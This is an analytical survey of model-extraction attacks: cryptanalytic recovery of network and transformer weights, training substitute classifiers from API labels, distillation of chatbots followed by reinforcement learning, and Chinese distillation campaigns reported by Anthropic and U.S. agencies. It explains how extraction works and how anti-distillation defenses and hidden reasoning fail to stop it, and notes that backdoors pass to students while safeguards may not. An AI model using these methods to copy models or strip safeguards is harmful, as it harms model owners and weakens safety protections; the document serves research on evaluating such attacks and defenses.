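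*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) showed that label-only attacks extend to some convolutional networks, a common design for images. But according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction*, nobody had a label-only attack on convolutional networks that use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works on smooth alternatives to ReLU, including GELU and SiLU, as long as the function becomes almost linear outside a narrow region. This assumption is weaker than requiring ReLU, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had considered the only assumption essential to their attack.

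Stopping one attack is weak evidence that a defense will stop the next. In 2020, adding noise or returning only labels was enough to break the best attack, but within five years attackers needed only labels. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* reports a new defense from North Carolina State University and quotes its first author, Ashley Kurian, as saying that there had been no way to defend against these attacks before. That overstates the case, since noise and limits on output had stopped particular attacks.

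### From ReLU networks to transformers

Chatbots use transformers, which, unlike these networks, take a sequence of tokens and mix information between them through attention. For each token, attention calculates how much weight to give the others and takes a weighted average. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The calculation is smooth and depends on the whole sequence, so there are no sudden changes of slope to find. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* that the older methods therefore don't work on attention.

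Several groups found other methods in 2026. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) recovered single attention heads in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, but they called their setting somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. Wang and colleagues recovered six heads at once, with each token represented by only eight numbers. In November Lin, Ma and colleagues attacked small artificial transformers with several layers, but their attacker sees every token's final internal numbers, calculated in 128-bit arithmetic.

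The largest result for transformers came in December, when Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a whole transformer block with 1,049,088 parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. A transformer consists of many similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part that processes the attention part's output. The two parts are hard to separate because the attacker sees only their combined output. Zheng and colleagues start with inputs for which they already know the attention weights. For example, if the input is a single token, all the attention weight must go to that token. They use these inputs to measure the attention heads' combined effect, calculate what reaches the feed-forward part and recover its weights. They then use longer sequences to separate the heads, and finally adjust all the weights together to fit the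 observed outputs.

Zheng and colleagues' attack also works when the block calculates with less precise numbers, which had been a major obstacle. To estimate a slope, an attacker divides the difference between the outputs for two nearby inputs by the distance between those inputs. If the inputs are 0.0001 apart and the outputs are accurate only to 0.001, the estimated slope can be off by 10 or more. For one of the two kinds of feed-forward network they tested, Zheng and colleagues avoid using such close inputs. They recover the weights by first training a wider imitation on inputs that are further apart, then calculating how the imitation's output curves.

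All 72 runs succeeded. The block's output was off by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its size in 64-bit arithmetic, and by 0.8 percent in BF16, a 16-bit format. These errors were measured on 256 random test sequences per block, so they aren't worst-case bounds like those in the 2020 results.

The newer attack needed 0.26 queries per parameter for the largest block in 64-bit arithmetic, while the 2020 attack needed about 30 for its largest network. But each query to the block returns 256 numbers instead of one, so the newer attack used about 65 numbers per parameter, more than twice as many as the older one.

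| Attack | Architecture | Precision | What the attacker sees | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | 64-bit | All raw scores | 1,572,000 parameters, with over 99% label agreement |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | ReLU, up to three hidden layers | 64-bit | One raw number | 100,480 parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention only | 64-bit | One raw number | Six heads, tokens of eight numbers |
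| Zheng and colleagues | One complete transformer block | 64-, 32- and 16-bit | The last token's full output | 1,049,088 parameters |

The gap between these networks and chatbots has narrowed in some respects. In 2020, no attack could handle attention, smooth activations or 16-bit arithmetic, but one attack now handles all three together. The biggest LLaMA model still has about 62,000 times as many parameters as the largest block. Zheng and colleagues also used random weights instead of trained ones, and left out the signals that mark each token's position in the sequence. Adding more blocks may also be difficult, because an error of 10⁻⁴ was enough to stop the 2020 attack at the third layer, and the BF16 error after a single block is already about 80 times as large.

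The gap in access has hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues let the attacker send any numbers as tokens and read the block's output directly. Larkspur's customers can only type text, so they can't move an input gradually in a chosen direction, and they see at most a few probabilities after dozens of blocks have processed the text. For a chatbot behind an ordinary API, the last layer is still the largest part that anyone has publicly recovered.

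### What the hardness results protect

Mathematical results also limit what any attacker can do, but they protect less than their wording suggests. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks require an enormous number of queries to copy. For example, a network might return zero unless four particular pixels each have one specific brightness. With 256 brightness levels, the four pixels have 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. Each query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so the attacker may need billions of queries to find the exception. In general, k pixels with p levels each require up to pᵏ queries.

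This rules out full functional equivalence, but an attacker who makes no queries can submit a copy that always returns zero and is wrong on only one input in 4.3 billion. That copy is (0, 10⁻⁹)-functionally equivalent to the original. The theorem protects rare behavior that leaves no trace in the model's other answers, such as a reaction to a secret trigger, but not what the model does for ordinary customers.

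Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights. They do this by comparing a network that always returns zero with one that returns something else only if some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Finding out whether the two networks ever differ means finding out whether such numbers exist, which can take exponentially long with known methods. This makes it hard for evaluators to certify that a copy is perfect, but a thief can use a perfect copy without proving that it is one.

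A third result, from earlier work, concerns attackers who train an imitation instead of calculating the weights. For deep networks with random weights, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with depth if the learning method relies only on noisy averages over the data, as ordinary training does. This limit does not apply to the direct attacks, because they use precise outputs for individually chosen inputs. The result is also weak evidence about networks trained for a useful task, because their weights are far from random.

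## Training a substitute that matches accuracy or predictions

An attacker who only wants a model that does the same job as the target doesn't need to recover the target's weights. The attacker can send the target many inputs and train a new model on them, using the target's answers as labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behavior, 47 of them for image classifiers.

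Suppose a rival wants to copy Larkspur's classifier, which decides whether a customer's message reports fraud. The rival collects 10,000 messages, sends each one to Larkspur's API and records the answers. It trains its own classifier, the substitute, to give the same answers, then tests it on 1,000 messages that it didn't use for training. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes attacks that repeat the querying and training. The attacker creates new inputs from the old ones, gets the target's labels for them and trains the substitute again, continuing until the query budget runs out.

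The rival can measure the substitute's fidelity by sending Larkspur the 1,000 test messages and counting how often the two models give the same label. To measure accuracy, it needs someone to work out the correct labels.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose Larkspur's classifier and the substitute each get 90 of 100 yes/no questions right. If they get the same ten wrong, they agree on all 100, because each question has only one wrong answer. If they have no wrong answers in common, they agree on 80. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In general, if the accuracies are a and b, agreement on yes/no questions lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|.

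Two classifiers that are each 99 percent accurate must agree on at least 98 percent of inputs. High fidelity to a very accurate target may therefore show only that both models learned the same task. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found evidence of this when they trained 180 substitutes against each of three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The substitutes matched the targets much more often when the targets were right than when they were wrong, so more accurate targets allowed higher fidelity.

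The same paper introduces joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right. An evaluator can use it to calculate how many of the target's mistakes the substitute repeats:

(fidelity − joint accuracy) / (1 − target's accuracy)

If Larkspur's classifier is 90 percent accurate, fidelity is 92 percent and joint accuracy is 87 percent, the substitute repeats 97 percent of the classifier's correct answers and half of its mistakes.

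*Dagger* (2026), which presents an attack on models of networks such as social graphs, uses accuracy to judge theft of intellectual property and fidelity to judge reconnaissance, in which the attacker prepares a later attack on the target. Fidelity may be too coarse for reconnaissance. An attacker designing inputs to fool Larkspur's classifier should measure transferability, the share of inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the target. An attacker trying to learn whether a person's record was in the training data benefits from matching the target's confidence, which label agreement doesn't measure.

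### Rare and hostile inputs

A fidelity score applies only to inputs like those in the test. If one message in 100 describes a new type of scam, a substitute could answer all of those messages differently from Larkspur's classifier and still have 99 percent fidelity, even though a fraudster would care mostly about those messages.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use a model's explanations of its answers, warns that a substitute with high fidelity on ordinary data can still miss whole branches of a decision tree. Testing on random inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did to measure uniform error, helps find these branches. An evaluator worried about fraudsters should also test the substitute on the kinds of altered messages they would send.

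Jagielski and colleagues measured how much the choice of test inputs matters, as part of an argument that randomness in training limits the fidelity of any trained copy. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Even when both are fixed, graphics processors can introduce small differences. If two copies trained on the same answers give different predictions for an input, at least one doesn't match the target on that input, and the attacker's data didn't determine which.

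They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and repeated each training run ten times.

| Test inputs | Fidelity with the target's starting weights and data order | Fidelity with different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random images | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers concluded that even an attacker with the target's exact training set couldn't exceed about 93.4 percent on ordinary images, a limit specific to this task and training method. In another of their experiments, a trained copy of a classifier for photographed house numbers reached 97.61 percent. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was only about 90 percent, which left more room for disagreement.

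The paper also describes the figures in the table both as fidelity and as agreement between the trained models. If they measure agreement between copies, the cap on fidelity is looser. Two copies that disagree on 6.6 percent of inputs could each differ from the target on half of those, giving them an average fidelity of 96.7 percent. The drop for adversarially altered images is more useful for judging reconnaissance, because a copy that appears to match the target on 93 percent of ordinary images may match it on only two thirds of the altered ones.

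Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examined how copies with similar fidelity can differ in individual cases. They trained a reference copy of a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, then made thousands of variants by randomly switching off a small share of its neurons. Fidelity stayed near 96 percent, but at least one variant disagreed with the reference copy on 30 to 74 percent of the images, depending on the attack and on how many neurons they switched off.

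Those percentages overstate how unreliable an attacker's copy would be, because rare disagreements add up across 5,000 variants and an attacker ends up with only one. No single variant disagreed with the reference on more than about 4.4 percent of images, which is a better guide. The variants all came from a single theft, so they don't show how much copies from separate thefts would differ.

### What the target added on ImageNet

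Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a much larger classifier, with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, but not their labels, and had to get labels from the target instead. The researchers counted the attack as a success only if the copy beat a similar model trained on ImageNet's own labels.

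The table gives top-five scores, which for accuracy means that the correct label only has to be among the model's five best guesses.

| Attacker's model | Share of ImageNet | Accuracy with ImageNet's labels | Accuracy with the target's answers | Fidelity with ImageNet's labels | Fidelity with the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.95% | 84.18% |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 84.96% | 86.36% |
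| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 93.93% | 94.64% |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 95.11% | 96.24% |

The attack succeeded in every row, but the target's answers added at most 1.4 points to either score. In the last row, a model that had never queried the target already had 95.11 percent fidelity to it, and the attack raised this to 96.24 percent. Reporting only the final figure would overstate the attack's effect, because almost all of the agreement came from learning the same task.

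A better training method can also raise a substitute's accuracy and be mistaken for a better attack. In one version of the attack, the substitute was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no labels. The best substitute reached 64.5 percent top-1 accuracy. Training with the rotation task and ImageNet's labels gave 62.5 percent, and ordinary training on those labels gave 61.2 percent. Of the 3.3-point gain over ordinary training, the rotation task accounts for 1.3 points and the target's answers for 2.

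On CIFAR-10, the researchers used MixMatch, a method that learns from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. With 250 answers from the target, the copy reached 87.98 percent accuracy. Ordinary training on 250 answers reached 53.35 percent, and the target itself scored 95.75 percent. The attack needed very few queries, but the attacker started with all 50,000 of the target's training images and lacked only the labels.

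### Data the attacker already has

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, asked what an attacker like this gains beyond labels for data they already hold. Papers often assume that extraction saves the attacker the cost of collecting and labeling data. But attacks differ in how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's, what unrelated data is added and how queries are chosen, and any of these could explain a good result.

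To separate them, Shafran and colleagues started with an attacker who has a random subset of the target's training inputs and sends the target only those. They tested this attacker on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Share of the training inputs the attacker has | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
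| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The attacker could then add unrelated queries, such as random images or photographs of house numbers, until the total matched the size of the training set. These queries improved results by up to 50 percent for an attacker with 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training inputs, but by at most 1.4 percent for one with half of them. Relevant data mattered more than the additional queries.

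Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the correct labels from the dataset. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, and in most cases they learned at about the same speed. The target had served as a "labeling oracle", meaning that the copies gained little from it beyond labels.

This seems to conflict with the review in *Attackers Can Do Better*, which reports that every earlier paper comparing probabilities with labels found probabilities more useful. The amount of relevant data explains much of the difference. For an attacker with 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 inputs and many random images, using probabilities instead of labels raised accuracy from 26.43 to 47.24 percent. With 10 percent of the inputs, it raised accuracy only from 81.31 to 82.56 percent.

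Shafran and colleagues also built a version of the target that gave consistent but false answers when its confidence was low, to stop attackers from learning about the real task through unrelated queries. The accuracy of attackers who sent such queries fell toward, and sometimes below, that of attackers who sent none, though it fell less in some of the language attacks. This experiment is harder to interpret because the altered target also gave false answers to ordinary inputs. At the strictest setting, its own accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5 to 2.3 percent. The mildest setting is the fairer test because the target's accuracy was still 91.4 percent.

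Attackers without relevant data can still succeed, but they need either a very large query budget or a target whose answers to unrelated questions happen to be informative. One attack in the study invents its own inputs and can copy the CIFAR-10 classifier well, but it uses 20 million queries.

### The no-target baseline

These results suggest a better way to score an attack:

gain = (score with the target's answers) − (best score the attacker could reach without them)

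A comparison of what the attacker can achieve with and without the attack should assume the same data, money and computing power in both cases. Suppose Larkspur's classifier is 90 percent accurate and the rival's substitute is 88 percent accurate. The substitute is within two points of the target, but the attack's gain depends on how accurate a classifier the rival could have trained without it. If the rival could have paid people to label its 10,000 messages and trained an 87 percent accurate classifier, the attack gained one point. If it could have afforded to label only 500 messages and reached 75 percent, the attack gained 13 points.

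The no-target baseline therefore depends on the price of labels. Shafran and colleagues estimated that labeling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 (4 cents per image) through Amazon. The 20-million-query attack costs less than Amazon's labels only if each query costs under $0.00012. They put the break-even price at 80 cents per query for an attacker who has 5 percent of the images and makes 3,000 queries.

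That 80-cent figure overstates what a query is worth to the attacker. It comes from comparing the price of 3,000 answers with the price of labeling all 60,000 images, but the attacker could have Amazon label the same 3,000 for $120. If the target's answers are no better than those labels, a query is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4 cents. By the same reasoning, the 250 answers in the MixMatch attack replaced about $10 worth of labels.

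### Cheap labels as a loss to the owner

An owner could reply that cheap labels are a loss in themselves. At $0.50 per thousand queries, the price that Tramèr and colleagues cited in 2016, the target would label the 3,000 images for $1.50. The attacker would save almost 99 percent of Amazon's price by using work that the owner had paid for. (At that price, the 20-million-query attack would cost $10,000, far more than having people label the whole dataset.)

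The reply is strongest where correct labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception to their argument. If a specialist charged $5 to label a scan, labeling 3,000 scans would cost $15,000. An attacker who couldn't pay that couldn't train a model on correct labels instead, so most of the copy's accuracy would count as gain from the attack.

The owner's loss is harder to establish when labels are cheap. If the rival could have built nearly the same classifier for another $118.50, Larkspur would probably have faced the same competitor without the theft. The rival has still taken something by breaking Larkspur's terms, but the copy's accuracy doesn't measure how much. An evaluator can report both the gain in accuracy and the money saved.

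The study measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether correct labels would be enough for an attacker who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target. It also covers classifiers, whose answers contain little more than a label, so its findings may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot's answer can include a whole explanation or computer program, so a copy may learn much more from it.

### Baselines in recent papers

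Many papers still report too little to calculate the gain. Of the 44 papers on image classifiers that *Attackers Can Do Better* lists, 26 measured only accuracy, six only fidelity and 12 both. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* found that few of the 47 papers it reviewed explicitly stated their threat models. It had to infer most of them from the experiments, including what data the attacker was assumed to have.

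"Baseline" can also mean the target's own accuracy, as it does in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025). In that paper, one copy of a clothing classifier reached about 88.16 percent accuracy after 5,000 queries, against a baseline of around 92 percent. This comparison shows how close the copy came to the target's accuracy, but not how well the attacker would have done with 5,000 correct labels.

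*A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) likewise subtracts the copy's accuracy from the target's and treats a larger gap as a sign that the target is harder to extract. Its targets were trained with a privacy method that adds noise. If the noise makes a target less accurate, the gap can shrink even though the copy is no better.

Defense papers often compare copies of a protected target with copies of an unprotected one. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) makes this comparison using the same queries and training method for both copies, and measures capability as well as fidelity. The comparison shows how much the defense reduced the attacker's gain, but not how large that gain was without the defense.

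In *RADEP*, Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of comparison for a defense that includes training the target on altered inputs. They define both accuracy and fidelity but omit the detailed fidelity results, which matter for judging reconnaissance, "for brevity" because the two measures followed similar trends. They report that copies of the protected targets were consistently less accurate, although in one test on clothing images the copy's accuracy rose from 81.44 to 82.51 percent.

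The undefended attack in that study may have been weak. On CIFAR-10, it had a budget of 100,000 queries, but the copy was only 42.8 percent accurate when the target returned labels alone. Jagielski and colleagues got 53.35 percent from ordinary training on 250 answers. Their setup was different and gave the attacker probabilities, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify checking how well an attacker could do with the starting images and correct labels.

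Measuring at a single query budget can also hide how weak or strong an attack is. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) measures fidelity after 500 queries, which doesn't show whether the copy would keep improving with more. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries. Adding a model trained without access to the target to the same graph would show how many queries, if any, the attacker needs before the target becomes useful.

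In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) come closer to the comparison that Shafran and colleagues propose. They argue that an attacker who sees only labels gains no more than any equally accurate source of labels would provide. Their attacker had all of the target's training images but no correct labels. Without a defense, full probabilities gave 81.44 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and labels alone gave 81.55 percent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.34 and 47.01 percent.

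Ullah and Khojasteh's defense changes the probabilities but never the top label. It lowered the accuracy of copies trained on the probabilities by 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 points on CIFAR-100. Fidelity fell from 83 to 52 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 49 to 31 percent on CIFAR-100. As they acknowledge, an attacker can avoid this damage by training on the top labels instead. Against that attacker, the defense lowers the best available accuracy by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on CIFAR-10.

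## Extracting a language model's capabilities by distillation

An evaluator can test a copy of a classifier by counting how often it gives the same label as the original, but exact matching doesn't work for a chatbot, because it can give the same answer in different words. Suppose a bank's customer asks why their card has stopped working. Larkspur's chatbot replies, "We blocked your card after a suspicious payment," and a rival's replies, "One payment looked odd, so your card is on hold." The replies share few words but tell the customer the same thing. If the rival's chatbot had replied, "We unblocked your card after a suspicious payment," nearly every word would match, but the answer would be wrong. Even a perfect copy of the weights could fail a word-for-word test, because the server picks among likely tokens partly at random, and a reply with 20 places where either of two words would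 do can be written in about a million ways.

Evaluators therefore judge distillation by how much the copy gains on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), whether it has learned a particular skill such as writing software, or how much time and money its developer saved.

The usual way to copy a chatbot's abilities is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes it as a staple method for making models smaller and cheaper to run. In the original version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs don't reveal enough for that. "Distillation" therefore now usually means training on the text of another model's replies. RAND counted distillation as an attack on weights even though the student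 doesn't receive the teacher's weights.

### Gain at equal cost

As with classifiers, the gain from distillation is the student's score minus a no-target baseline. Here the baseline is the score the same student would reach if the attacker spent the same amount of money on something other than the target's outputs.

Suppose a rival has $100,000 to improve an open-weight model that answers 40 percent of a set of banking questions correctly. If the rival spends $20,000 on collecting Larkspur's replies and the rest on training, the model reaches 74 percent. If it spends the whole budget on human-written examples and training, the model reaches 71 percent. Larkspur's replies therefore account for only 3 of the 34 points gained in the first case.

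Other measures could make the same attack look more serious. On disputed payments, which Larkspur's chatbot handles unusually well, the two versions of the rival's model might score 25 points apart. If reaching 74 percent without Larkspur's chatbot would have cost $160,000, the rival saved $60,000.

### What the experiments measured

Published experiments rarely compare methods at equal cost. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares students trained on reasoning traces (a model's written-out working) with a student trained only on questions and final answers. The student model was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, and it was tested on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

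| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces added about 50 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 on MATH. The untrained student scored 0.76 percent on GSM8K, which suggests that it seldom gave an answer in a usable form, so much of the 50-point gain may come from learning to write out a solution. Results for the three teachers were within about 3 points of each other on GSM8K. A free open-weight teacher might have done nearly as well, in which case an attacker would gain little by targeting a commercial model. *DistillGuard* (2026) uses a more realistic starting point, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions,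 because a real attacker wouldn't start with an untrained model.

A real attacker probably wouldn't stop after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems with checkable answers and training makes its correct attempts more likely. Both methods used the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every model but one, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

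The combination works because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to build on. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent. Reinforcement learning can then make that rare success reliable. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, even when it improved single-attempt accuracy less.

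The right baseline for a capable attacker is therefore a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Adding distillation still improved on that baseline, but the experiment did not control for cost. Both approaches used the same questions, but the attacker who combined them also paid for the teacher's answers and an extra round of training. Javaheri and colleagues could test the combination only on mathematics and on models with up to 3 billion weights.

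Further training also changes which defenses appear to work. Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's replies so that they make poor training data. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at settings that lowered the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Right after distillation, students of the altered teachers did worse than a student of the unaltered teacher, but after reinforcement learning the students at the two milder settings had almost caught up. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and it would leave the teacher too weak for any company to sell.

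Most providers also hide a model's full reasoning and give customers a summary. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on data derived from the summaries with students trained on the full reasoning. The two groups performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning has also leaked in full. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that the most recent leak came through a flaw at OpenAI. If the small-model results hold for larger models, such leaks would give an attacker little more than the visible summaries already do.

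Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack by two conditions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and these must produce a real gain on agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology. To test its defenses, which shorten and paraphrase some of the text that customers see, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its service. The defenses clearly reduced the gain in coding and hacking, but the biology results were mixed. Javaheri and colleagues list this test among the evaluations that stop right after distillation, so it probably overstates how much the defenses would hinder an attacker who continued with reinforcement learning.

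### Whether safety behavior carries over

A student model can learn more than the skill its developer wanted. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tests this with backdoors, which are behaviors planted in a model and activated by a trigger. It compares students trained without a teacher, students trained only on the teacher's text, and fully distilled students also trained on the teacher's scores for possible tokens.

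The paper measures how selectively a student shows the planted behavior. In a test with Qwen, the average score was 0.013 without a teacher, 0.398 with text alone and 0.513 with full distillation, so text alone accounted for 77 percent of the effect. In a test with Llama, the averages were 0.030, 0.108 and 0.190, so text accounted for 49 percent. That share ranged from about 26 to 61 percent across the three Llama runs, but the text had a measurable effect in every run. This matters for attacks through an API, where customers usually get only text.

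Safety training may carry over less well. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. Neither statement includes refusal rates for distilled models. Still, there are good reasons to expect some loss. A company that collects solutions to programming problems will see few refusals, so its student model has little chance to learn to refuse. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are also separate programs that block dangerous requests, and these aren't part of the model the student imitates.

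A student without Claude's safeguards may still have others, since its developer may add safety training before or after distillation. To measure the effect of distillation, an evaluator would have to compare how often the student refuses dangerous requests when trained with and without the target's outputs, just as for a benchmark score.

### What Anthropic counted

OpenAI has complained of unauthorized distillation since early 2025, and Google has also reported it. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers.

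| Company | February account | September account | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
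| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The seventh company, SenseTime, has no count either. Anthropic says it bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

The counts cover different periods, so they aren't a fair ranking of the companies. They also depend on correctly linking each account to a company. Anthropic cites matching internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. But the same resellers often serve several customers, and some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

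An exchange with a model isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic traced roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges.

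The number of tokens is an estimate. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in the February account. It compares this with a 20-billion-token dataset used late in the training of Olmo 3, an open model. Under the same assumption, the estimate for Alibaba would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, but exchanges that only grade an answer could be far shorter.

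Any gain in capability must also be inferred. Anthropic says that Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that in Anthropic's own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough for a significant improvement. This is reasonable evidence that the campaigns could have worked, but it doesn't show how much the Qwen models improved. Measuring that would require comparing them with a version of Qwen trained without Claude's replies, which probably only Alibaba could make.

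### The September 2026 advisory

The U.S. National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger claim in their September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

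The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak reasoning, because a company can collect a great deal of data and gain little from it. The advisory also says that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development and lowered its cost, but it doesn't say by how much. It calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That may be right, but the advisory doesn't estimate the missing cost, so readers can't tell how much higher the true figure is.

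The advisory's list of source models is easier to check. The advisory says DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, then updated both lines. The table compares ten of the listed models with DeepSeek's releases.

| Listed source model | Release | Next release in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 lines |
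|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

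The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names OpenAI used. They are probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek can't have distilled them in the stated period. Either the period is too short or the list includes later campaigns. DeepSeek could have distilled these models for later versions of V3, which would make the mistake minor.

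Only two of the models in the table, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, existed when DeepSeek released the original R1, the model that made it famous. The accusation that Quanta Magazine described in 2025 concerned o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which isn't on the agencies' list. The list may support a claim about DeepSeek's later models, but it is little evidence that R1 originally learned to reason from an American model.

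Two other claims in the advisory have similar problems. The advisory says that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Gemini 3 Pro came out a few weeks after M2, so at most it helped with an update. The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up because the safeguards got in the way. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, but Anthropic's account doesn't confirm the claim.

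These errors don't refute the basic accusation, which Anthropic's account supports for five of the six companies (all but StepFun). But they make the advisory a poor source on which data went into which model, and any estimate of the gain depends on that information.

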